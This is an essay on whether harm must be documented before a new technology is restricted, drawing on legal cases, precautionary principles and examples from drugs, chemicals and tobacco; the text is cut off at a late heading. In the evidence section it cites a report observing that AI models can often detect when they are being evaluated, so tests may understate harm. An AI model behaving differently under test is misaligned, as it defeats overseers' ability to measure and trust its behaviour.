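# Must harm be documented before a new technology is restricted?

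## What does it mean to require documented harm?

Governments restrict many technologies, including medicines, pesticides and nuclear materials. They often have to decide whether to restrict a new technology before anyone knows much about its effects, and people disagree about what a government needs to know first. Opponents of a restriction point out that nobody has shown that the technology has hurt anyone, while supporters answer that its makers have not shown that it is safe. People have made these arguments about industrial chemicals, cloning and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

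Opponents of a restriction ask for documented harm, which is an injury or loss that has happened, that someone has recorded, and that investigators have traced to the technology. Harm can go undocumented because nobody records it or because nobody traces it to the technology. A factory worker may fall ill and never see a doctor, or may see one who records the illness but doesn't know what caused it. A restriction is any legal limit on a technology, however mild, from a duty to publish test results to a permanent ban.

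A person who says "show me the harm" takes a position, often without noticing, on four questions: who must prove harm, how strong the proof must be, what kind of evidence counts, and which measures must wait for it. Thierer (2016) answers all four in *Permissionless Innovation*, a book from the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University. He writes that policymakers should have "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm" before they limit in advance what people may do with a new technology. Under this standard, policymakers must prove harm, the evidence must be clear, and predictions don't count. Preventive limits on use must wait for that evidence, but the wording leaves open whether a duty to publish would have to wait too.

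A person can accept one of these answers without accepting the others. Someone can agree with Thierer that the state should have to prove harm and still think that a good animal study is enough proof. Someone else can accept his whole sentence for bans but reject it for warning labels.

### Who must prove, and how strongly

The debate over restricting new technology borrows legal vocabulary, including the term "burden of proof." *What is burden of proof?*, a reference page by the New York Courts' librarians, uses the definition from *Black's Law Dictionary*, under which the burden determines which litigant loses when there is no evidence on a question or the answer is too difficult to find. The burden therefore matters most when evidence is scarce, as it usually is for a new technology.

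The term "burden of proof" covers two duties. A party with the burden of producing evidence must offer enough that a judge or jury could rationally find in its favour, while a party with the burden of persuasion must convince them. A legislature can assign these duties to different parties. For instance, it could require a pesticide maker to hand over toxicity studies and still leave a government agency to persuade a court that the pesticide is dangerous.

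A presumption is an instruction to take something as true until somebody brings evidence against it. In American federal civil cases, under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (1975), a presumption normally requires the party it disfavours to produce evidence, but it doesn't shift the burden of persuasion. In politics people tend to use the word in a stronger sense, with the criminal trial in mind, where the prosecution must persuade to a very high standard. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *In re Winship* (1970) that the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt gives "concrete substance" to the presumption of innocence. Thierer draws on that association when he complains that precautionary policy treats innovators as "guilty until proven innocent". Depending on its wording, a law that "presumes" a class of chemicals hazardous might place a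 similarly heavy burden of proof on manufacturers, or it might only require them to produce their data.

The standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be, is a separate matter. The case of Frank Addington, a Texas man, shows how a court sets that standard. Addington had been in and out of mental hospitals for six years when police arrested him in December 1975 for threatening his mother. She petitioned for his indefinite confinement. Two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous to himself and to others. Addington conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed the danger, and he argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence, meaning "more likely than not", was enough.

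In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court set the standard of proof for involuntary psychiatric commitment between the usual civil and criminal standards, at roughly "clear and convincing" evidence. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court, explained that a standard of proof serves to "allocate the risk of error" between the parties. In a dispute over money, the two sides can share that risk about equally, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all the risk because a wrongful conviction is so grave. Burger held that Addington, who stood to lose his liberty, should not have to bear half the risk of a mistake. But psychiatric diagnosis is uncertain, and Burger doubted that a state could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person is both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. Requiring such proof would have kept many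 patients from care they badly needed.

The case is useful because Texas wanted to restrict someone for what he might do, much as preventive regulation restricts a technology for harm it might cause. Burger based the standard of proof on what each side stood to lose, and he noticed that a standard suited to past events may be impossible to meet for predictions. The parallel is loose, though, because Addington already had a record of assaults in hospital, and the case concerned a person's liberty. A product has no liberty to lose, although its makers and users have interests, some of them weighty.

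### What counts as evidence

The evidence people cite in these disputes varies in how directly it shows an actual injury. The most direct evidence is an injury that investigators have traced to the technology, as when a patient's liver fails and her doctors rule out every cause except a new drug. This is documented harm in the full sense, and the only kind that counts under a strict reading of "actual harm".

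A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. When two airliners pass within a hundred metres of each other, nobody is injured, but investigators may learn as much from how it happened as they would from a crash. Thierer's sentence does not clearly cover near misses, because they are real events whose serious harm is hypothetical.

Proxy evidence comes from something that stands in for the people at risk, such as laboratory rats, cell cultures or a similar substance with known effects. An injury to a rat is real, but someone still has to infer from it what would happen to humans, usually at a smaller dose. Todt and Luján (2014), in *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation*, describe short-term tests and "weight-of-evidence" approaches, which judge a body of findings together, as ways to give regulators usable knowledge when conventional science leaves too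 much open. Critics reply that such methods fall below the standards of sound science, so the disagreement is at least partly about which kinds of evidence to accept.

People can provoke a failure on purpose in a test, as car makers do when they drive dummies into walls, or compute one with a model or simulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, covers the most capable general-purpose AI models. It counts as evidence modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The weak point of such evidence is the inference from the test to the world. That inference can be weaker than usual with AI because models can often detect an evaluation, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, so a test might understate the harm a model would do in use.

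Reasoning from a known mechanism is the kind of evidence furthest from an actual injury, because it requires no event at all. Bommasani and colleagues write that "we do not need to observe a nuclear weapon explode" to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. They are right, because physicists understand chain reactions and blast well enough to calculate the result with little uncertainty, though the example is also persuasive because people have seen nuclear weapons explode. Few technologies have harms that can be predicted so directly. A prediction about a food additive depends on digestion, metabolism, dose and the differences between one body and another, and an error about any of these can make it wrong. The nuclear example therefore shows that evidence can be conclusive before anyone is harmed, but not how strong such evidence is in other cases.

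Bommasani and colleagues also reason from how earlier technologies turned out, and they concede that no two situations are entirely parallel.

How closely evidence is tied to an actual injury is a poor guide to its strength. If ten people who live near a new radio mast complain of headaches, their headaches are real and recorded, but they are weak evidence against the mast until somebody compares the street with other streets. The physics of a nuclear bomb is very strong evidence that it would cause harm, even if it has never hurt anyone. A rule that demands "actual harm" therefore specifies the kind of evidence required, while the standard of proof determines how much there must be and how good it must be.

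### Which measure has to wait

Restrictions range from slight to total. A government may simply require makers to disclose what they know, let outsiders assess a product, or report accidents after it goes on sale. Regulators call this last duty adverse event reporting, and Bommasani and colleagues emphasise it in their advice. Compulsory tests and warning labels are somewhat stricter. Restrictions then progress through limits on who may use the technology and where, licences, and temporary moratoria to a permanent ban. The law professor Sachs defends shifting the burden of proof to makers in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), and treats everything from warning requirements to outright prohibition as possible precautionary regulation.

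One standard of proof is unlikely to suit every kind of restriction. A mistaken ban deprives people of all the technology's benefits, while a mistaken reporting duty takes some staff time and money. If a standard of proof divides the risk of error according to what each side stands to lose, as Burger held, a maker who stands to lose little has a weaker claim to strict proof.

Requiring documented harm before imposing a reporting duty is also circular, because such duties are one of the ways harm gets documented. A government that may not require accident reports until somebody has documented accidents must wait for the information those reports would supply. Sachs found a similar problem in the American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood before Congress rewrote much of it in 2016. The Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict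 a chemical, yet the act required no routine risk assessment, and basic toxicity data did not exist for the vast majority of chemicals in everyday goods.

Mild measures such as a reporting duty still need some justification, though less than a ban does. Sachs himself warns that even labels and warnings can be expensive and complex, and he would not have governments impose them for trivial dangers or without credible evidence of a risk.

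### False alarms and missed harms

Whatever standard a government picks, it will sometimes restrict a technology that would have done no serious harm (a false alarm) or fail to restrict one that goes on to do serious harm (a missed harm).

As a made-up example, suppose a regulator with imperfect evidence has to rule on a hundred new products, ten of which would do serious harm if sold freely. Under a demanding standard, it might restrict four of the harmful products and one of the harmless ones, which makes six missed harms and one false alarm. Under a looser standard, it might restrict nine of the harmful products and twenty of the harmless ones, which makes one missed harm and twenty false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, but with evidence of a given quality, a regulator can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

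Statisticians call a finding of harm where none exists a false positive, and a failure to detect real harm a false negative. Todt and Luján report that writers on the subject often contrast the methods of academic science, which guard mainly against false positives, with precautionary methods, which guard mainly against false negatives. They also report an objection from Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and prominent critic of precaution, that errors of either kind can have serious social consequences. An unconvinced scientist can suspend judgement and run another experiment. A regulator can order another experiment too, but must decide whether the product may be sold in the meantime.

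### Permissionless innovation and two kinds of precaution

Permissionless innovation is Thierer's name for the policy of allowing new technologies by default and dealing with problems as they appear. He puts the burden of proof on those who want preventive regulation. They can meet it by making "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society, and he accepts that governments should restrict uranium and bazookas. This standard differs slightly from the one in the sentence about actual harm, because a case that an invention *will* bring harm is a prediction, and a good enough prediction would apparently be sufficient. Thierer is consistent about who must provide the proof but less consistent about what kind of evidence is enough.

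His opponents usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which Todt and Luján think is several different principles under one name. Two texts show the range of these principles.

At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, 172 countries adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" must not be used "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". States are to apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". The principle therefore specifies how serious the threat must be, that measures must be cost-effective, and who should act, but not who has to prove their case or how strong the proof must be.

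The other text, which has far fewer signatories, is a statement that 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists agreed on in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). When an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", they wrote, precautionary measures should follow "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". This resembles Rio, except that the harm need not be serious and the measures need not be cost-effective. Unlike Principle 15, the statement also calls for the burden of proof to fall on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

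Sachs calls principles like Rio's weak and those like Wingspread's strong. The weak principle concerns when a government may act. The strong one also shifts the burden of proof to the maker, who must show acceptable safety before use, as American law already requires for new medicines. How much the maker must show is again a separate choice. The Wingspread participants set no standard, although the conference announcement refers to vouching for an activity's "harmlessness", which is a demanding test. Sachs limits his own version to serious threats and would let a legislature require less, such as proof that the benefits outweigh the risks.

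Thierer defines the precautionary principle as the belief that innovations should wait until their developers can prove that they will cause no harm at all. This definition fits anyone who holds the strong principle with the strictest possible standard, but it does not fit Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. A government could accept Principle 15 and still agree with Thierer that the state must carry the burden of proof. It would disagree with him about what evidence is needed, because Principle 15 lets a threat justify action before any damage has occurred.

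## Why wait until harm is documented?

People who want governments to wait for evidence of harm give five main reasons: restrictions limit liberty, people learn about a technology by using it, restrictions prevent benefits, restrictions tend to last, and officials and rival firms might abuse them. Each argument can succeed or fail independently, and most of them support something weaker than requiring that harm be documented.

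### Liberty

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people. On this view, people are free by default, so a government that wants to restrict a technology carries the burden of proof. In *Don’t ban new technologies; experiment with them carefully*, the philosopher Muldoon (2019) objects on these grounds to precautionary bans, which he thinks reverse the liberal default by forbidding whatever the law doesn't specifically allow.

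Mill's principle determines who must prove harm, but it doesn't require that the harm has already happened. Preventing harm means acting before it occurs. Mill accepted, for example, that a government could make sellers of poisons label them and keep a register of buyers, even though these rules restrict customers who have hurt nobody.

The argument is weaker when a technology endangers people who never chose it. A family living beside a solvent factory breathes what it emits, and can reasonably say that the owner is the one interfering with them. A court can't use a presumption in favour of liberty to decide whose liberty comes first. Mill's defenders can answer that almost everything people do, including driving, puts others at some risk, so requiring people to justify every risk would forbid ordinary life. That is a good answer for small risks, but someone then has to find out how large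 the risk is, and the principle of liberty doesn't help them measure it. The presumption has more force when a technology mainly affects its willing users, or when a restriction limits a very personal choice, as defenders of procreative liberty argued about cloning.

### Learning from use

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people discover what is dangerous largely by trial and error, and that a society that permits only trials it already knows to be safe will learn very little. Thierer builds his case for permissionless innovation on the same idea. The argument is that nobody can foresee most of the effects of a new technology, so a rule written in advance will address the harms that people happened to imagine. By using the technology, people find out which harms are real and which remedies work. Economists have built formal models on the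 similar premise that only use reveals the risk.

Muldoon's example is the rental scooter, which companies put on city pavements without asking local governments. By early 2019 *Consumer Reports* had found more than 1,500 injuries, which Muldoon compares with 38.5 million rides, or roughly one known injury for every 26,000 rides. The true rate is probably higher, since some injuries must have gone unreported, but nobody could have produced even this rough figure before people rode the scooters. Muldoon would let courts handle the early cases and write new rules only if a pattern emerges.

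Chisholm (2026) adds, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, that printing, photography and aeroplanes all caused alarm, that many feared harms never came, and that the real risks were often ones few people had foreseen. His examples are technologies that most people now value, which makes the pattern look more reliable than it is. Including asbestos would have weakened his argument. A U.S. Senate committee reported in 1970 that 20,000 of 50,000 people who had worked with insulation were likely to die of diseases caused by asbestos fibres.

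People learn from trial and error only if they notice the error, trace it to its cause and can still correct it. Muldoon accepts that prevention makes sense for air pollution and for lead in drinking water, because a child who drinks the lead lives with the effects for good, but he believes that most new technologies do no irreversible damage. However, people may not know at the start which kind of technology they have. Someone who favours learning from use can reply that makers should begin with small trials, so that the first mistakes are small too. This is sensible advice, but a government that enforced it would be restricting the technology before anyone had documented harm.

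### Benefits that never arrive

Chisholm observes that when a regulator approves a drug that kills someone, there are hearings and headlines. If the regulator delays a good drug, patients die of their disease, and nobody can identify the ones it would have saved. False alarms therefore tend to leave less of a record than missed harms. An official who responds to visible failures will restrict too much, and requiring documented harm first might correct this bias.

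Restricting a technology before harm is documented can make people less safe. In *Reject the Precautionary Principle, a Threat to Technological Progress*, a short paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Gregory Conko points out that people often adopt new products because the old ones are dangerous. Muldoon argues that self-driving cars could crash millions of times a year and still be an improvement on human drivers, since there were 6.5 million car crashes in the United States in 2017.

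This argument is awkward for anyone who also insists on actual harm. A drug that nobody has taken has saved nobody, so its benefits are as hypothetical as the harms that Thierer would have policymakers disregard, and a rule that counts only recorded events would exclude both. Defenders can reply that researchers can often estimate the benefits lost to a delay. If a trial showed that a heart drug would prevent 2,000 deaths a year (a made-up figure), a year's delay would result in about 2,000 deaths, even though nobody could say which ones the drug would have prevented.

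The reply is sound, but it depends on an inference from the trial to people who never took the drug. A regulator who accepts that sort of inference about benefits has no good reason to reject it about harms. So the argument from unseen losses supports comparing the losses a restriction would probably cause with the harms it would probably prevent, much more than it supports waiting until somebody is hurt.

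### Circularity and lock-in

The pseudonymous prof serious, a chartered engineer who works on complex software, worries in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (October 2026) that some restrictions are circular. Officials restrict a technology because they don't understand its risks, but the restriction stops the experiments that would reveal those risks. Years later the officials understand no more than they did, so their original reason still seems to hold. The essay, which uses AI as its main example, also argues that designers build around whatever the rules require while a technology is young, and that a legislature can repeal the rules much more easily than engineers can undo the designs.

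Chisholm's example of a lasting restriction is the American rule that drone operators must keep their aircraft in sight unless they obtain a waiver. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed relaxing the rule in 2025, but the change had not taken effect when he wrote in 2026. The example shows that rules can be slow to change, but not that this rule was a mistake. The waivers presumably let some operators gather evidence in the meantime.

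Whether a restriction preserves ignorance depends on what it forbids. A ban on research stops the experiments, but a duty to test before sale forces someone to run them, as drug companies do in clinical trials. Without such a duty, people may also stay ignorant, as they did about the toxicity of most chemicals in everyday American goods. The engineer's worry still partly applies, because tests before sale can miss rare effects and may be too expensive for small firms. A legislature can address some of the worry about lasting rules by giving a restriction an expiry date, so that its supporters have to come back with evidence, though this doesn't change designs that engineers have already built around the rule.

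### Abuse

People can imagine harm from almost anything, so a government that may act on conjecture alone can ban almost anything. Mill warned in *On Liberty* that governments abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, since nearly any freedom might help somebody commit an offence. Conko thinks regulators already abuse the precautionary principle in this way. He writes that it gives them "nearly unbridled discretion", and that they use it against unpopular technologies but not against organic farming or homeopathic remedies, which he says often carry greater risks than the innovations that might replace them. He gives no figures to support that comparison.

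Established companies may also gain from a restriction. Chisholm argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs that start-ups cannot, and he cites the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why small, concentrated interests often defeat large, scattered ones. The engineer asks whether publicity about AI risks might help the leading AI companies in the same way.

A requirement of documented harm would leave these incentives in place and change who benefits from them. A company that already sells a risky product benefits when its critics must show that people have already been harmed, particularly if the company holds the data. Olson's theory applies here too, because an industry is usually a small, concentrated interest, while the people its product might injure are numerous and scattered. Requiring evidence that a court can check is a better protection against arbitrary bans, and that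 evidence can be a toxicity study as well as an injury. Forecasts need close examination because an expert can shade them more easily than a death certificate, but that doesn't justify ignoring them.

### What the advocates would require

The philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" in the 2000s in response to the precautionary principle. He puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction, and requires them to count the opportunities it would destroy as well as the harm it would prevent. He also wants any restriction to be proportionate to the probability and size of the effects. Only uncertain effects need a probability estimate, so More allows governments to act on predicted harm.

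Conko would require regulators, "where possible", to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that a new product will do more harm than good before they keep it off the market. This is a demanding standard, about the same as the one Burger set for Addington's confinement. But it concerns what a product *will* do, so a forecast could meet it. In one respect it is stricter than a demand for documented harm, because a regulator who had documented a hundred injuries would still not meet it if the product did more good than harm. Conko applies the standard only to keeping products off the market, so his proposal leaves open what a regulator must show to require a label or an accident report.

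IPI's *Permissionless Innovation vs. the Precautionary Principle*, an article from another market-oriented institute, comes closest to requiring documented harm. It recommends leaving innovators alone "unless harm can be demonstrated". But it also criticizes precautionary rules for lacking evidence of "concrete potential harm", which suggests that demonstrating potential harm would be enough. Chisholm prefers to rely on existing laws against fraud, negligence and discrimination, but he too allows for a rule before anyone is hurt. Lawmakers would have to name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to that danger.

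The engineer's proposal is the most developed. It calls for an observatory with the technical staff to examine how people use a technology and detect harm as it emerges. The observatory would receive relevant data and reports of incidents and near misses, and people affected by the technology could bring problems to it. It could refer problems directly to bodies able to quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Although the essay warns against regulating for "speculative harms", prof serious would allow action on much less than documented harm, writing that "evidence from testing and near misses should allow action before people suffer harm".

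It may also need a mild restriction from the outset, because an observatory can't inspect a company's systems unless the company shares its data voluntarily or the law requires it to. The essay doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before the observatory's partners may intervene, or whether the company or the state loses if the evidence is unclear. Those questions would matter a great deal the first time a test went badly and the company disputed the result.

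### The benzene ruling

Benzene, an industrial chemical also present in petrol, causes leukaemia in people who breathe a lot of it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million, but its policy for any substance that causes cancer was to presume that no level is safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. By OSHA's estimates, the new rule would have required about $266 million of investment and up to $205 million in first-year running costs, and would have reduced exposure for about 35,000 workers.

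In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show, with substantial evidence, that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million posed "a significant risk of material health impairment".

Under this formula, OSHA had to be more than 50 per cent confident that the risk was significant, but the risk itself could be far below 50 per cent. Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour, but that a one-in-a-billion chance from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant.

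OSHA had objected that any such burden would force it to wait for workers to die. Stevens replied that it did not have to "wait for deaths to occur before taking any action" and did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and err on the side of protecting workers too much. It could also require air monitoring and medical tests below the exposure limit, to check whether it had set the limit too high. OSHA therefore had the burden of proving a risk, at the ordinary civil standard.

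The ruling has less authority than its fame suggests. Only three of the nine justices supported the passage on the burden of proof. A fourth, Lewis Powell, agreed that OSHA must find a significant risk, but not that it must always quantify that risk. Stevens was also interpreting a single statute, and he acknowledged that Congress had sometimes placed the burden on those who claim that a toxic substance is safe.

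Later cases show that the test can be met, but that experts' agreement on the need to monitor a hazard may not be enough. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's exposure limits for cotton dust. Four years later the Secretary of Labor considered cottonseed oil mills. According to a Justice Department brief, all the medical experts agreed that the dust there had some biological activity similar to that of dust in textile mills, and all recommended medical surveillance, partly to gather the evidence needed to assess the risk accurately. The Secretary still found "not sufficient evidence of significant risk" that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce.

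### Real and conjectural harm in free-speech law

American governments face a more demanding test when a restriction affects speech. A 1992 law required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, because Congress feared that the companies would drop the stations and ruin them. When the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the law in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will relieve them "in a direct and material way". Four justices supported that part of his opinion, and the Court sent the case back for more evidence.

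Kennedy did not use "real" to mean "documented". In the same opinion he accepted that legislators often rely on "deductions and inferences for which complete empirical support may be unavailable". Stevens went further in a concurring opinion, writing that Congress could reasonably have inferred the danger even with no evidence that a cable company had ever dropped a station.

When the case returned, the new evidence was mixed. Only 31 broadcast stations had closed while cable companies were free to drop them, one of them after a tornado destroyed its transmitter, and about 263 had opened. But growth in broadcasting had slowed from 4.5 per cent in 1986 to 1.7 per cent by 1992, and closures were becoming more frequent. Kennedy upheld the law in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System Inc. v. F.C.C* (1997), writing that Congress "is under no obligation to wait until the entire harm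 occurs". He asked whether Congress had drawn a reasonable conclusion from substantial evidence, even if the evidence could also support the opposite conclusion.

The U.S. Supreme Court asks for much more when a law restricts speech because of its content. California banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors, and the games industry sued. Under "strict scrutiny", the test for such laws, a state must have a compelling reason and must restrict no more speech than it needs to. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that California had to identify an "actual problem". The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, and asked the Court to accept the legislature's prediction instead. Scalia refused, writing that California bore the risk of uncertainty and so "ambiguous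 proof will not suffice".

The proof was weak. Most of the studies found correlations, and the effects were small. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert had conceded in a similar lawsuit that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced the same effects. Scalia thought that even proof of causation would not have been enough, because California had not restricted cartoons and let any parent overrule the ban. Justice Samuel Alito found the law too vague and agreed that it was invalid, but he thought the majority was too confident. He warned that a developing technology may have important effects on society "that will become apparent only with time".

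*Brown* comes closer than the other rulings to requiring documented harm, but it doesn't apply to every law that burdens speech. In 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, 9–0, a law that would in effect ban TikTok, which had 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it (SCOTUSblog, *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*, 2025). Congress feared that China would use the company to collect Americans' personal data. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the justices accepted that forecast "even if China has not yet" used its relationship with the company in that way. But the record showed that China had spent years gathering data on Americans by other means, and the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and that they were deferring to Congress on national security.

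In free speech law, a mild restriction can require stronger evidence than a severe one. The justices struck down a California law that fined shops up to $1,000 for selling a violent game to a child, because the state lacked proof of harm. Yet they upheld the law Congress passed to shut off the whole TikTok platform, which rested on a prediction of harm. The main reason for the difference is that California's law targeted the content of speech and the justices found that the TikTok law did not.

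## Why act before harm is documented?

People who want governments to act earlier argue that waiting for documented harm uses the first victims as test subjects, gives makers a reason not to look for harm, delays action until change is expensive, and lets interested parties prolong the wait. Many who hold this view would put the burden of proof on the maker, as the law already does for new medicines in the United States and for some chemicals in Europe.

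### The first people hurt

If a government must wait for documented harm, the people who use a product first, or who live near the factory, become its test subjects, usually without knowing it. In 1937 a Tennessee drug company, S. E. Massengill, dissolved an early antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had checked the flavour and appearance but not the toxicity, because no law required it to. More than a hundred people died, many of them children.

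Those deaths came within days or weeks. If years pass between exposure and injury, many more people use the product before anyone notices the harm. Suppose a million people a year start using a product that injures one user in a thousand, ten years after first use. When the first injuries appear, ten million people have used it. Even if the government bans it that day, about 10,000 of them will be injured.

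Defenders of waiting can reply that someone always has to be the first to use a new product. Clinical trials also expose people to unproven drugs, and, as Chisholm argued, a rule that keeps a good drug off the market harms the people it would have helped. But trial volunteers have agreed to the risk, there are relatively few of them, and doctors monitor them and can stop the trial. So a government can let people learn from use without letting a company sell an untested mixture to everyone. The harm from delay is still a drawback of any system that requires approval before sale.

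### Strategic ignorance

A chemical's maker knows the formula and the customers, and is usually in the best position to test the chemical. But if the state has to prove harm, the maker has little reason to test it. The company can already sell the chemical, so it gains nothing from a clean result, and regulators and injured customers' lawyers could use a bad result as evidence. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "strategic ignorance", and Sachs uses her idea to explain the shortage of toxicity data under the old Toxic Substances Control Act.

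Some 84,000 chemicals had entered American commerce at the time, and basic data existed for only a few thousand of them. Companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of a new chemical, but they had to include health data only if they already had it or could reasonably get it. About 15 per cent of the notices included any. The EPA could order tests, but each order took two to ten years, and it had issued orders for only about 200 chemicals.

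Companies often test products when no law requires it, because a firm whose chainsaws maim careful users will be sued and lose customers. Sachs agrees that liability works reasonably well for chainsaws, surgery and skydiving, where people know the danger and can trace the injury. It works much less well when a cancer appears twenty years after exposure to a chemical the person never knew was there. His explanation fits the American record, although incentives were only one factor. Congress had also exempted more than 60,000 older chemicals from routine testing, and testing them all would have been expensive under any rule.

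Putting the burden of proof on the maker gives it a reason to run tests, but also a reason to make them come out well. AI developers who choose which test results to publish face a similar temptation. A regulator who relies on a maker's data therefore has to specify how the maker runs the tests, and has to check some of the results independently.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could change it cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Refiners and car makers, for instance, had relied on leaded petrol for decades before governments phased it out. Requiring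 documented harm delays decisions until this later period.

Collingridge's own example also shows the danger of acting early. A British royal commission studied the motor car in the first years of the twentieth century and thought its most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. If Parliament had followed the commission's advice and written strict rules, it would have regulated dust, and designers might then have built cars around those rules. This is the kind of lock-in that Collingridge fears.

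Collingridge distrusted forecasts, and he recommended that governments favour technologies and decisions that are cheap to correct if they turn out to be wrong. For example, a city might first allow a new kind of vehicle on only a few streets and keep its trams running. This approach costs money, but it doesn't depend on predicting correctly which harm will occur.

### Manufactured doubt

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how American tobacco companies fought the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer. Epidemiologists had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and in 1953 researchers produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin. That December the heads of the largest companies met in New York and asked a public relations firm for help. They soon promised in hundreds of newspapers to support research, and they set up a committee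 that funded it, including studies of other possible causes of disease. For decades their spokesmen said the link was unproven, and in 1969 a Brown & Williamson executive wrote that "doubt is our product".

If a restriction has to wait for proof of harm, anyone who profits from the product can gain by making harm harder to prove. Raising a question about a study usually takes far less work than answering it.

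However, tobacco is an awkward example for people who oppose waiting for documented harm, because its harm was documented. Doctors had recorded the deaths, and by the end of the 1950s researchers had strong evidence that smoking had caused many of them. The companies exploited a demand for certainty. A government that accepted the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", could have acted decades earlier without a precautionary principle. So the case is mainly an argument against setting the standard of proof too high.

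Opponents of a technology can manufacture alarm in much the same way. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, observes that European farmers invoke precaution to keep out American competitors, who are more likely to grow genetically modified crops. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, accepts that all sides present their favoured reading of the evidence as what the science shows, but argues that established interests are the most likely to get a regulator to adopt theirs. This fits the tobacco companies, which had far more money than the epidemiologists. It may also fit the farmers, since they were the established interest and wanted the restriction. Requiring conclusive proof protects the public only from manufactured alarm, and even Sunstein writes that "no rational society requires" unambiguous evidence of harm.

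### Approval for new drugs

After the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. It required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but they could go ahead if the FDA did not object in time. Congress removed that default in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative widely prescribed in Europe, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Since then, companies have needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, and have had to show through well-controlled studies that it works, in addition to showing that it is safe.

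The company therefore has to produce the evidence and persuade the FDA, and the drug stays off the market until it does. Sachs considers this an especially potent form of the strong precautionary principle, because the default is a complete ban.

The company doesn't have to prove that the drug is harmless. Many cancer drugs make patients very ill, and the FDA approves them because the benefits to those patients outweigh the harm. This standard is less strict than the strong principle, which Ronald Bailey, a libertarian science writer, mocked by imagining a "Federal Leaping Commission" that would license a leap only if the leaper could prove that it would never hurt any living thing.

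Delay is the main drawback. Trials take years, and most patients outside them have to go without the drug until they finish. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after 1962, and he blamed the new law. Some of the missing drugs would probably have been useless, since an expert review for the FDA found that many drugs it had allowed before 1962 on safety alone lacked good evidence for the uses their makers claimed. But it is unlikely that all of them were useless. The FDA has since created faster routes for drugs that treat serious diseases, which shorten the wait and leave the burden of proof with the company.

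Sachs points out that the United States built the world's most innovative and profitable drug industry under this system. That is good evidence that a reversed burden doesn't stop innovation altogether, but it doesn't show how many more good drugs Americans would have had under a looser law.

### "No data, no market"

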